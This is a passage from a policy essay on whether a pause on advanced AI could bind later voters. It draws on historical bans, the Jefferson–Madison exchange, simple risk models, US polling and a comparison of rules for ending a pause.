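Pressure on the moratorium has grown since researchers developed gene editing, which can make small changes to a plant's own DNA. The 2021 extension explicitly included gene-edited plants, according to *Switzerland extends its GMO moratorium, explicitly covering gene-edited GM plants* (2021), by the campaign group GMWatch. In 2022 parliament asked for a law that would allow such plants after a risk assessment, and the government later planned to present a bill in early 2026. The industry association scienceindustries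 complains that the government's draft would make the new methods impossible to use in practice. The business federation economiesuisse opposed the long extension in *Gentech-Moratorium* (2025) because it would delay those methods. The moratorium, which voters adopted for five years, remains in force in 2026, twenty-one years later.

The Swiss moratorium on genetically modified crops is also narrower than it sounds. *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, a page from the federal biosafety committee (EFBS), notes that it does not cover field trials or the sale of genetically modified food and animal feed, so researchers can continue experimenting and people lose fairly little.

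### The Antarctic ban and its way out

The ban on Antarctic mining has much stronger legal protection. In 1988 the states that govern the continent under the Antarctic Treaty negotiated an agreement that would have allowed mining under strict rules. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* recounts how Australia and France refused to bring it into force and pushed for a ban. The states signed the ban in Madrid in 1991, and it took effect in January 1998.

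The Antarctic mining ban has no end date, as the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* explains, although many people think it ends in 2048. The procedure for changing the ban becomes easier that year, under a provision reproduced in the Biodiversity Center of Japan's *Article 25*.

1. Until January 2048, lifting the ban requires the agreement of every consultative party, meaning every state with a vote under the Antarctic Treaty.
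2. After that, any one of these states can demand a conference to review the protocol.
3. The conference can adopt a change by a majority of the parties, if that majority includes three quarters of the 26 states that had a vote in 1991.
4. The change takes effect only after three quarters of the current voting states have ratified it, including all 26 of the original ones. A proposal to lift the mining ban must also contain binding rules for deciding whether and how mining may go ahead.
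5. If the change has not taken effect within three years of its adoption, any state may give notice that it is leaving the protocol. It is free two years later.

Even if a conference met and voted for mining in 2048, a state could not use the exit before 2053. The United States insisted on this clause in 1991 because it did not want any single state to be able to block a change forever. The clause is better designed than the usual right to leave on a few months' notice, because a state can use it only after a large majority has agreed that the rule should change, and not merely because it finds the ban inconvenient. An AI treaty could copy this arrangement, although in a treaty led by two superpowers a large majority would amount to both of them.

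States have repeatedly reaffirmed the ban on Antarctic mining. They did so in 2016, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Antarctic Treaty Members Reaffirm Commitment to Mining Ban* (2016), and again in Helsinki in 2023, when three quarters of the voting states sponsored the resolution, as the US embassy told Daily Maverick (2024). Campaigners are still uneasy, and some protested in Cape Town in January 2023 when the *Karpinsky*, a Russian ship that has surveyed the Antarctic seabed for oil and gas, called there. ASOC, a coalition of environmental groups, considers a major change unlikely in *The Antarctic Treaty*, partly because the parties struggle to agree even on new protected areas.

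The ban on mining in Antarctica is still in force in 2026, and nobody has come close to breaking it. But mining there would be so expensive that states have given up very little so far by forbidding it. Nobody mines Greenland's ice-covered interior either, though no such treaty applies there.

### Which parliament may loosen the debt brake

Germany's debt brake limits borrowing, not technology, but it is an example of a strongly entrenched rule that governments badly wanted to escape. Parliament wrote it into the constitution in 2009, limiting the federal deficit to 0.35% of national income after adjustment for the business cycle. In November 2023 the Constitutional Court used it to stop the government from moving €60 billion of unused pandemic credit into a climate fund. A year later the governing coalition collapsed in a quarrel over whether to suspend the brake.

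The Christian Democrats under Merz campaigned to keep Germany's debt brake and came first in the election of 23 February 2025. Within two weeks they agreed with the Social Democrats to loosen it. In a speech quoted by Courthouse News, Merz argued that Germans had lived with a false sense of security for a decade and that the country had to rearm quickly.

A constitutional amendment needs two thirds of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, which meant 420 of the 630 seats in the new Bundestag. The Christian Democrats, the Social Democrats and the Greens together would have 413. The far-right AfD and the socialist Left would hold 216 between them, enough to block any amendment. According to OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, the AfD rejected borrowing for investment, the Left opposed borrowing for defence, and the other parties considered negotiating with either of them unacceptable.

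But the new Bundestag was not due to meet until 25 March, and under the constitution the old one kept its full powers until then, so Merz and his partners called the old one back. On 18 March, 512 members voted for the amendment, 23 more than necessary, and the upper house approved it three days later, as Oppenhoff's *Bundestag adopts historic fiscal package* (2025) reports. The main changes, according to Clean Energy Wire's *German parliament adopts reform to allow €500 bln new debt*, are that defence spending above 1% of national income no longer counts towards the limit, and neither does a new €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate projects.

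Heidi Reichinnek, a leader of the Left, called the use of the old parliament "deeply undemocratic" (DW, 2025). The Constitutional Court let the vote go ahead but did not decide one member's complaint about the rushed procedure (*Noerr's Federal Constitutional Court dismisses summary motions against resolution by 20th Bundestag*).

Reichinnek had a point, since voters had already elected a new parliament when the old one changed the constitution. Yet about two thirds of the incoming members belonged to parties that supported the change, and in the new parliament those parties would have been seven votes short of passing it. Each side could claim to speak for a majority. If anyone still represented the voters of 2009, it was whoever could gather the third of the seats needed to block a change.

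The amendment, which the outgoing Bundestag passed in its last week, also binds the new parliament. An ordinary majority cannot restore the old limit, because that would again require two thirds, as would any further reform in 2026.

An AI pause with a two-thirds rule would create the same incentive. A government that lost the necessary votes in an election would still have a few weeks to use its old majority to lift the pause, or to impose one, before the new parliament sat. The outcome would then depend on when the vote was held, even if nobody had changed their mind about AI.

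### Whether the legal protection made the difference

The table compares the six cases as they stood in early December 2026.

| Case | Device | Duration | How it ended or stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, nuclear power | Statute, then also a constitutional act from 1999 | 48 years so far | In force |
| Sweden, nuclear phase-out | Advisory vote, parliamentary decision and later statutes | 30 years | Parliament repealed it by two votes in 2010 |
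| Germany, nuclear exit | Statute | 2002 to 2010, and again from 2011 | Complete since April 2023 |
| Switzerland, modified crops | Constitutional clause for five years, then statutes with end dates | 21 years so far | In force until the end of 2030 |
| Antarctica, mining | Treaty that requires unanimity until 2048 | 28 years so far | In force |
| Germany, debt brake | Constitutional rule that needs two thirds to change | 16 years in its original form | An outgoing parliament loosened it in 2025 |

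The strength of the legal protection explains surprisingly little about why these bans lasted. The Swiss moratorium had constitutional protection for five years and has survived for sixteen more without it, although parliament had to vote for every extension. Austria's ban was an ordinary statute during the years when it was most at risk. In both countries, later majorities mostly still supported the ban. Such bans last because people agree with them, so they offer little evidence about what would happen if people stopped agreeing.

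A two-thirds rule would have changed the outcome in Sweden. With 346 members voting, repeal would have needed 231 votes instead of 174. The phase-out would then have stayed in force against the wishes of most Swedes, on the basis of a referendum that gave voters no chance to support nuclear power. Some defenders of entrenchment would accept that result, but it is hard to present it as Swedes keeping their own word, because adults under 48 when parliament voted had been too young to vote in the referendum.

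The debt brake constrained a government that wanted to escape it, blocking tens of billions of euros of borrowing and helping to bring down a coalition. It did not prevent a large change once the main parties agreed on one and found a parliament that could pass it. This suggests that a constitutional rule can constrain one government for some years, but not once enough parties agree to change it. One case can't establish that, and the brake's defenders could reply that 16 years of lower borrowing was worth having.

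These six cases are all well known, and a different selection would give a different picture. Belgium, for instance, adopted a nuclear phase-out in 2003 and repealed it in 2025. Few historians study bans that parliaments dropped after a year or two, or bans on things nobody wanted. The survival rate among these six is therefore almost no guide to whether another ban would last.

The larger difficulty is that most of these countries gave up little. Austria lost one power station, and Switzerland lost some genetically modified crops that its farmers had little reason to plant. Germany gave up the most, since its reactors had supplied more than a fifth of its electricity in 2010, but it could burn coal, build wind farms and buy power from its neighbours. The bans also did not stop imports. Austrians can use electricity from foreign reactors, and Swiss law allows imported genetically modified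 feed.

A worldwide pause on AI would close that route, because there would be no foreign supplier of the forbidden systems. A pause in one country would leave it open, because people there could buy the systems from foreign companies that had never stopped. If AI's supporters are even half right about what advanced AI could do for medicine and growth, a worldwide pause would require giving up far more than any of these six rules did, and the loss might grow every year. In Sweden, where reactors supplied around two fifths of the electricity, an advisory vote and an ordinary law closed only two of them.

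## Whether earlier voters may bind later ones

Thomas Jefferson thought that every law should expire after 19 years. He made the case in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter he wrote from Paris on 6 September 1789, while France was drafting a constitution. He asked whether one generation has a right to bind another, a question he believed nobody in Europe or America had raised.

### How Jefferson arrived at 19 years

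Jefferson started from the principle that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, meaning they may use it and enjoy what it produces during their lifetimes.

1. A man's natural right to his land ends when he dies. Whoever has it next holds it under the society's laws, so he has no natural right to make them pay his debts out of it.
2. A society has only the rights of its members added together, so it cannot burden its successors either.
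3. Suppose that a whole generation is born on one day, comes of age at 21 and dies at 55. Its members can bind themselves for 34 years when they are 21, for 33 years when they are 22, and for one year when they are 54.
4. In reality people are born and die every day. A decision therefore stays valid until most of those who were adults at the time have died.
5. To find out how long that takes, Jefferson used a table of 23,994 deaths from the French naturalist Buffon. If that many people were born every year and died at the ages in the table, the society would contain 348,417 people over 21. Half of them would be dead after 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years.

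Thomas Jefferson argued in 1789 that debts, laws and constitutions all lapse after nineteen years, when he calculated that most of the adults alive at the decision would have died. Enforcing one for longer, he wrote, is "an act of force, and not of right". If the population is stable, people who have come of age since the decision also become a majority of adults at that point. Americans now live much longer, so the same method would give nearer thirty years.

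Jefferson's argument limits how long a law can bind later voters, but it doesn't settle most of the cases that worry people about an AI pause. If one majority adopts a pause in 2027 and another wants to lift it in 2035, most of the voters will be the same people. Jefferson could also have accepted the Swiss moratorium on genetically modified crops, because parliament has kept renewing it.

Jefferson anticipated the reply that laws need not expire, since later voters can repeal them. He wrote that repeal would be as good as expiry only if the majority could always get its way. In practice, he argued, representation is unequal, factions capture public bodies, and bribery and private interests sway legislators. With an AI pause, these obstacles could work in either direction. A minority of senators might keep the pause in force after most voters had turned against it, or rich companies might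 buy a repeal that most voters opposed. An expiry date helps in the first case but makes the second worse, because the companies would only have to block a renewal.

### Madison's reply

Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (4 February 1790) that the idea was a great one, but he doubted that it was compatible with "the course of human affairs".

One of Madison's objections was that by nature the living have a title only to the unimproved earth, so they owe something for the improvements that earlier people made. A generation may also borrow money to repel an invader, and its descendants benefit from the victory. Madison thought the American debt from the War of Independence might be of this kind. He asked only that later generations not owe more than they had received.

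This test is sensible for a pause but hard to apply, because voters in 2035 may be unable to tell whether the pause prevented a catastrophe. If it did, it resembles a war debt, since the voters who bear the burden are alive because of it. If the technology would have been safe anyway, they have inherited a delay in medicine and growth and received nothing in return.

Madison also feared that laws with a fixed expiry date would lapse before legislators renewed them, because the obstacles that make it hard to repeal a bad law make it just as hard to renew a good one. If every law expired on a fixed date, most property rights would vanish unless legislators acted in time. Property would lose value as the date approached, and people would fight over what should replace the old rules. A pause on AI would be especially vulnerable to a lapse, since a company could prepare a training run for the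 expiry date and start it before legislators had agreed on a renewal.

Madison's last argument was about consent. He thought a majority's right to bind a minority comes from an agreement rather than from nature, and that strictly speaking everybody has to accept the agreement first. People who come of age later have never accepted it. Unless society can assume that they consent when they don't object, every law would need a new unanimous vote each time somebody turned 21.

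Tacit consent is a reasonable basis for the many old laws that hardly anyone thinks about, but a much weaker one for a disputed pause. Madison would infer consent only "where no positive dissent appears", and a majority that votes to lift a restriction is clearly dissenting. Tacit consent can therefore justify a pause while few people care about it, but not once a later majority demands release.

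Madison ended by partly conceding the point. He said he would be pleased to see Congress adopt Jefferson's principle as a curb on unjust burdens that the living place on their successors, but he had little hope that it would.

### Self-government over time

The American legal scholar Jed Rubenfeld thinks Jefferson's principle rests on a mistaken idea of freedom. In *Freedom and Time* (2001), he argues that people are not free simply because they do what they want at each moment. Much of what they value, such as a marriage or a life's work, consists in making commitments and keeping them over many years. He thinks a nation likewise governs itself by making commitments and keeping them, sometimes against what most citizens currently want. He therefore sees a constitution that holds the nation to those commitments as part of democracy.

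Rubenfeld distinguishes commitment from precommitment. Someone who ties himself to a mast still treats the will of a single moment as decisive; he only prefers an earlier moment to a later one. People keep interpreting a commitment, and may eventually have good reason to revise it.

The obvious objection is that a commitment binds only the people who made it. A husband who is tempted to leave can remember making his vows. Voters in 2060 will share a country and its institutions with the voters of 2027, but most of them will have had no part in the commitment. Rubenfeld answers that a people is a real agent that lasts for generations. That may be a fair way to describe a nation's history, but it gives a 20-year-old who wants to change the law no reason to accept that she made it.

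Rubenfeld's view is most persuasive for principles that many generations have argued over and reaffirmed, such as freedom of speech in the United States. A new pause has no such history. It would start as the will of one majority at one time, and Rubenfeld denies that this is self-government. Later electorates could turn the pause into a lasting commitment by repeatedly choosing to keep it, but as long as they did so, there would be no opposing majority to bind.

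### Why waiting can be worth it

Supporters of a pause have a better argument that doesn't depend on who adopted the pause. People can lift a pause, but they may not be able to undo a superintelligence. If a majority builds a system that nobody can switch off, it has in effect passed a law that its successors can never repeal. Restraining that majority would protect the choices of everyone who comes later, and Jefferson might well have agreed.

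Economists have studied this kind of decision since the 1970s, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed developments that permanently destroy a natural area. They showed that if better information is coming, waiting can be right even when the expected benefits of building exceed the expected costs, because it keeps both options open.

Suppose that building a superintelligence now gains 10 if it is safe and costs 100 if it fails, and let p be the chance of failure. Waiting reveals whether it is safe but cuts the gain to 8, and never building is worth 0. Building now is worth

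10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p.

People who wait will build only if the system turns out to be safe, so waiting is worth

8(1 − p) = 8 − 8p.

Waiting is better when 102p is greater than 2, which means the chance of failure, p, is above about 2%. At 5%, for example, building now is worth 4.5 and waiting is worth 7.6. Building now is better than never building at any risk below about 9%, so someone can favour waiting and still reject a permanent ban. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome was 5%.

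The result depends heavily on the assumption that waiting reveals the truth. If it reveals nothing, people take the same risk later for a smaller benefit. The table shows how high the risk must be before waiting is better.

| Chance that waiting reveals the truth | Waiting is better if the risk of failure is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 3.8% |
| 25% | 7.4% |
| 10% | 8.4% |
| 0% | 9.1% |

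In the bottom row, people who wait never build at all, so the pause has become a ban.

Whether people learn from waiting depends on what happens in the meantime. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* reports the philosopher's view that gradual progress would make the danger visible. People now have to extrapolate to see why advanced AI might be dangerous, but closer to the threshold they could look at what existing systems do. Much of that evidence, however, would come from more capable systems, which a pause would stop developers from training. Researchers could still study the models they already have. If Amodei is right that earlier models had little to offer such research, they would learn more from the models available in 2026 than from those available in 2023.

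### From waiting to binding

The calculation gives a later majority a reason to wait, but it doesn't justify taking the decision away from them. If voters in 2035 accept the figures, they will keep the pause without being bound to it. Binding them makes a difference only if they would otherwise lift the pause when they ought to wait, so the argument must also claim that they would be yielding to temptation.

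Suppose that voters have the present bias from the earlier launch example, so they halve the weight of everything that isn't immediate, and that the gain from building arrives at once while the cost of failure comes later. They value building now at 10 − 60p and waiting at 4 − 4p, so they will wait only if the risk, p, is above about 10.7%. Since waiting is a mistake for everyone when the risk is below 2%, a binding pause helps only between those two figures, and only if the voters really are biased.

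A vote to build won't show whether the majority is biased, because an unbiased majority with good evidence of a 1% risk will vote the same way as a biased majority that believes the risk is 5%.

The irreversibility argument favours a pause because people can lift one, so each device that makes lifting harder weakens that advantage. If two states have locked their chips until 2032, a majority in 2030 cannot lift the pause. If a long halt scared investors away for good, as wolajacy predicts, the pause might become irreversible too. The argument still supports a temporary lock, because a few lost years are far less serious than extinction, but it gives very little support to a ban that later voters could never remove.

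### People who die during a pause

About 60 million people die every year, and anyone who dies during a pause loses the whole benefit. Cutting the gain from 10 to 8 makes the delay look like a small loss that everybody shares.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers the question from the standpoint of people already alive. He compares superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", since everyone alive today will otherwise die of something. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because a player who walks away from that game is safe.

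Suppose a person has 40 years left to live and a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400. Launching it raises their expected lifespan as long as the chance of failure is below 97%. Bostrom's simplest model gives the same limit, although he does not present 97% as an acceptable risk. His fuller models account for safety progress, discounting of the future and the falling value of extra years. He still finds that a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and that giving priority to the worst off favours moving sooner.

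Bostrom still supports some pauses. He often favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). Researchers are likely to learn the most from a delay at that point.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds this kind of acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He worries that AI will kill him before he is 65, though at 58 he might be expected to welcome a longer life. Bostrom warns that his paper leaves out other important factors, including the effect on people not yet born. Counting them can reverse the answer. If the loss from failure is 1,000 instead of 100 because it also wipes out future generations, waiting is better at any risk above 0.2%.

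By contrast, waiting is worth 0 to a terminally ill patient who thinks only of their own life. If failure is worth −5 to them because they have so little time left, they should prefer to build now at any risk below two thirds. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly finds that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept higher risks.

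The patient has a different stake from a healthy 20-year-old and is not biased towards the present. An electorate with more people like them may therefore change its mind about a pause without anyone's judgement getting worse. The 20-year-old can still object that other voters are risking her remaining sixty years. That is a strong reason to restrain them, but it doesn't depend on how anyone voted in 2027.

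### What voters have told pollsters

All this assumes an earlier majority with a considered view. Most of the polling comes from the United States, where it shows steady support for slowing AI down. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. YouGov got the same two figures in July. In an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults in late September, 64% chose "too quickly" (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans) and 8% chose "too slowly" (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). TechRadar's *most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* reports a higher YouGov figure of 71%.

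In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development. In December 2025, eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach over racing to stay ahead of countries like China, but *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) found little agreement on who should regulate AI.

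Support for stopping varies much more with the wording. The Future of Life Institute's figure of 64% comes from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults conducted that autumn. Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI and of the dispute about it. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that the 64% combines the 30% who thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI with the 34% who would allow it once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. People in these two groups could vote for the same pause in 2027 and then disagree about ending it.

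In the same survey, just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved that advanced AI was safe, and nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, so many people evidently supported both. In September 2026, adults surveyed for Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had to choose one of four options. Of these adults, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise concluded that Americans want to slow development without stopping it.

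Bryson Gillette polled 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026 and found that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, defined as AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). This result does not show that opposition fell from the 64% found a year earlier, because the later poll asked a different question of a different population.

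Views on the pace of AI don't seem to have changed much in three years. *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a compilation by the advocacy group Public Citizen, reports that 72% of voters preferred to slow AI development in August 2023 and 66% of Americans agreed that it needed to slow in March 2026, though the two questions differed. Expectations of harm have risen. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points in a year to 55%. By September it was 53%. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that in a separate series by Bentley University and Gallup, the share who thought AI did more harm than good had reached nearly 40%, up from 31% a year earlier, and was nearly half among people under 30.

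AI became far more capable between 2025 and 2026, and Americans became more wary of it. This fits poorly with the Ulysses argument, which predicts that AI will become more attractive as it gets closer. Perhaps the temptation will begin only when people can see cures that they or their families need. But companies and officials may be tempted while most voters are not, in which case the main task would be to make governments follow the current majority.

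### Whether anyone has made a considered choice

Respondents to Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey rated the benefits and risks of superhuman AI separately, and majorities accepted reasons on both sides. For example, 58% called an end to disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop it, and 66% called possible human extinction a good reason not to. They did not have to say how much of the benefits they would give up to avoid the risks.

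Ignorance alone doesn't seem to explain their caution. Among those who knew most about what current AI can do, 79% counted extinction as a good reason to hold back, compared with 48% of those who knew least. However, 52% of people who work in AI supported unrestricted development, an unusually high share.

Careful discussion might move opinion in either direction. In an experiment described by Stanford CDDRL, people who learned more about the use of AI in refugee resettlement, a welfare-to-work programme and parole decisions became more supportive of these uses. In October 2025, 202 Americans took part in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, but they discussed a Colorado consumer law about decision-making algorithms. A month later, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland drew up 20 proposals at the assembly reported in EPFL AI Center's *Citizens'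 Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). These exercises show that ordinary people can work through questions about AI, but they involved far too few people to give a country's consent to a binding pause.

A stable majority favors slower AI development, and a smaller, less certain majority favors stopping it. No majority has yet weighed a pause against its drawbacks and agreed to be held to it later. A country could still create one by holding hearings and then voting on a law that was explicitly hard to repeal.

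### Which changes of mind should count

Suppose that a country did this in 2027 and a later majority wants to be released. The majority's best claim would be new evidence that would have changed the earlier voters' minds too. In the example, tests that lowered the estimated risk from 5% to 1% would be enough. If they lowered it only to 3%, the later majority would need some other reason.

New voters have a different claim because they made no promise in 2027. They are entitled to decide the question afresh, and the pause's defenders owe them an argument about present dangers. They don't have to wait until they outnumber the original voters, since a few years of new adults can easily tip a close vote. Their arrival does not show that the pause is wrong, however, and Madison's worry about gaps is a good reason not to let it lapse automatically.

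A lasting change in values also means the earlier decision no longer binds. Irish voters put a ban on abortion into their constitution in 1983 with 67% of the vote and removed it in 2018 with 66%, after a citizens' assembly had studied the issue for months. Nobody under 52 in 2018 had been old enough to vote in 1983. It would be odd to say that only the 1983 voters expressed what Ireland really believed, which is Waldron's point about disagreement. An electorate might similarly come to care more about patients who are dying now and less about generations far in the future. It may act on those values, but within limits. A majority that accepts a 5% chance of extinction also accepts it for its opponents, other countries and people not yet born, and they may object even if the 2027 vote no longer binds anyone.

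Later voters should not overturn the earlier decision merely because they are impatient. Strotz advised trusting decisions about dates that are still far off, so one way to detect impatience is to ask voters whether they would also support lifting the pause two years from now. If they would, the nearness of the reward is not their reason, but if support collapses when the date is two years away, the earlier decision should stand. The test can mislead, because a patient with a year to live has an excellent reason to care about the date, and so does a government whose rival is about to break the agreement. But a later majority that has heard the evidence, waited, and still wants to lift the pause has at least as good a claim to be obeyed as the majority of 2027.

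## Who may end a pause, and on what terms

Somebody has to judge whether a majority that demands release has learned something or has only grown impatient. Krzysztof Pelc, a professor of international relations at Oxford, asks his graduate students how the shipmates in Homer know which Ulysses to trust. He opens his essay *Ulysses Unbound* with the same question. The essay is adapted from a November 2025 lecture and shares only its title with Elster's book. According to the University of Oxford's *The Lester B. Pearson Inaugural Lecture by Krzysztof Pelc*, he spoke about leaders as well as ordinary people, since governments also print money before elections or give lobbies what they want.

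Homer's sailors never had to answer Pelc's question, because anyone on deck could see when it was time to untie Ulysses. But if a fire had started at the foot of the mast, Ulysses would have had a good reason to be untied, and his crew, with wax in their ears, would have thought he was shouting because of the song.

A crew can therefore err by untying a man who is still under the spell or by keeping one tied who has good reason to be free. With an AI pause, the equivalent mistakes are ending it too soon and holding it too long. A rule that makes one mistake less likely usually makes the other more likely.

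### Dates, thresholds and findings

A pause with a fixed end date ends without anyone having to judge whether the danger has passed, and supporters who want more time need a new law. This guards against pausing for too long, but the date may have little to do with the danger. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially and still not be enough, so they would prepare for a much longer one.

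Carlsmith doubts that a worldwide halt could last for decades, because people could keep improving algorithms in secret. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, an illegal project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He notes that progress would probably slow during a pause, but a government could still choose an end date for good safety reasons and find that the pause had stopped being effective long before that date.

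Renewal votes have kept the Swiss moratorium on genetically modified crops in force, but they also put the burden on supporters, who must assemble a majority each time. Supporters can lose a vote even when most legislators still favour the pause, because of a crowded timetable or a quarrel about something else. If each renewal has a one in ten chance of failing this way, a pause that needs five renewals has only a 59% chance of surviving (0.9⁵). Legislators can reduce this risk by fixing the date of each vote in advance and forbidding amendments, as the US Congress has done for trade agreements.

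A two-thirds rule shifts the burden to the pause's opponents, because supporters can keep the pause by doing nothing as long as they hold just over a third of the votes. But the rule counts only how many people want to end the pause, not their reasons. Two thirds of a parliament might vote on impulse to end it for the prospect of a cure that every family can picture, while a sound but technical demonstration of safety might persuade only 55%.

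Referendums are most useful against a government that wants to end a pause for reasons its voters don't share, such as pressure from a lobby. They offer little protection when the voters themselves are tempted to end it. They also give power to whoever sets the question and the date. A government could, for example, hold the vote in the week after a medical breakthrough.

An expert finding is the only one of these methods that directly assesses the danger. The pause continues until the experts declare that the danger has fallen far enough, so its supporters need not act to extend it. Experts will tend to end the pause too late, because the public would blame them for approving a disastrous system, whereas patients who die waiting for a cure seldom know that anyone could have saved them.

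Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, criticises supporters of restraint who demand formal proof or near-total consensus before a pause ends. Waiting has risks of its own. He puts the annual chance of death for an average person at about 0.75%, and the annual chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence removed both dangers, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He expects the first few years of a pause to do that easily.

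His figures suggest asking experts how much safer another year of pause would make the technology. A risk of 2% that was falling by a point a year would be a reason to continue, while a risk stuck at 3% because research had stalled would be a reason to end the pause or to admit that it had become a ban. But nobody can measure the risk to within a tenth of a point. Researchers' estimates differ by tens of points, so the experts applying this test would have a great deal of discretion.

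### Asking more than once

A legislature can require several votes, spaced over time, before a pause ends, much as a crew that could not tell which Ulysses to trust might have asked him again an hour later. Kis reports that Waldron preferred this kind of delay to entrenchment.

Suppose that lifting a pause takes three votes, each a year after the last. A passing majority, which owes its numbers to a thrilling demonstration or a good advertising campaign, wins any single vote with probability 0.3. A settled majority wins with probability 0.9. If the votes are independent, the chances of winning all three are

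0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 for the passing majority and

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 for the settled one.

A settled majority is three times as likely as a wave of enthusiasm to win a single vote, and 27 times as likely to win three. But requiring three votes adds a delay of at least two years, and even a settled majority has a 27.1% chance of failing. If it can start again, it has about a 93% chance of succeeding within two attempts. New attempts also help the impatient, though. Over ten separate waves of enthusiasm, the chance that at least one gets through all three votes is 24%.

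This protection depends on the temptation fading between votes. If it is just as strong at the second and third votes as at the first, a majority that voted for release once will do so again, and the chance of release is 0.3, the same as with one vote. If there is an even chance that the temptation lasts, the chance of release is 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.09), or about 16%. If AI becomes so attractive that tempted voters also win each vote with probability 0.9, they will lift the pause 72.9% of the time, and nobody could distinguish them from a settled majority by counting votes. Asking Ulysses again works because the ship carries him out of earshot of the song, but a society that has paused AI may remain tempted for as long as the pause lasts.

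Nevada has used a rule of this kind since 1962. Voters there must approve a citizens' amendment to the state constitution at two successive general elections. According to Ballotpedia's *Voters in Nevada must approve Question 6, related to abortion* (2024), 17 amendments had faced a second vote by 2024, and 13 of them passed. Support fell between the two votes in 14 of the 17 cases, and the average change was a loss of 8.7 percentage points. Support fell most for an energy measure, from 72.4% in 2016 to 33.0% in 2018. Nevada Public Radio's *Aaron Ford wins, Nevada ballot measures pass and midterm turnout surges* (2026) reports that voters approved amendments on abortion and voter identification for the second time in November 2026, which brings the total to 15 passed out of 19.

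Nevada's second vote changes some results, but it is hard to say whether it removes mistakes. Some decline in support would be expected by chance, because only measures that pass the first time get a second vote. The energy measure would have ended the monopoly of a utility, which spent tens of millions of dollars opposing it before the second vote. A delay gives voters time to think, but it also gives rich opponents time to campaign. Voters elsewhere have been reluctant to bind themselves this way. Florida rejected a two-election rule in 2020, and North Dakota rejected versions of one in 2020 and 2024.

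The table compares the six rules.

| Release rule | Who must act to keep the pause going | Mistake it mainly guards against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed end date | Supporters, who need a new law | Holding too long | The date ignores the danger |
| Renewal votes | Supporters, at every renewal | Holding too long | One missed vote ends the pause |
| Supermajority | Nobody, if a large enough minority stays loyal | Ending too soon | It ignores people's reasons |
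| Repeated votes | Supporters, who must win at least one vote | Ending too soon | The temptation may last |
| Referendum | Supporters, who must win the campaign | Ending too soon under pressure from lobbies | Voters may be tempted too |
| Expert finding | Nobody, until the experts are satisfied | Ending too soon | The experts may never be satisfied |

A legislature can combine these rules. It could lift a pause by a single vote if an expert panel had found that the danger had fallen, and by three spaced votes otherwise. Suppose the panel issues this finding 80% of the time when a settled majority has learned something, and 10% of the time, wrongly, when a passing majority is only tempted. The settled majority then lifts the pause about 87% of the time instead of 73%, and the passing one 5.4% of the time instead of 2.7%. This seems a worthwhile trade, but it doesn't stop a majority whose temptation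 lasts through all three votes. To stop that, the panel would need a veto.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence would give scientists and the public each such a veto. The one-sentence statement, reproduced in full in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and controllably. This wording does not require a government to lift the prohibition even when both conditions are met.

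The condition requiring scientific consensus involves judgments outside science. A researcher may believe that a safe method exists and still doubt that a company in a race will use it, so a consensus that developers *will* proceed safely is partly a forecast of their behavior. How much risk counts as safe is also a moral question, so a government could ask scientists only to estimate the risk and let voters or their representatives decide whether to accept it.

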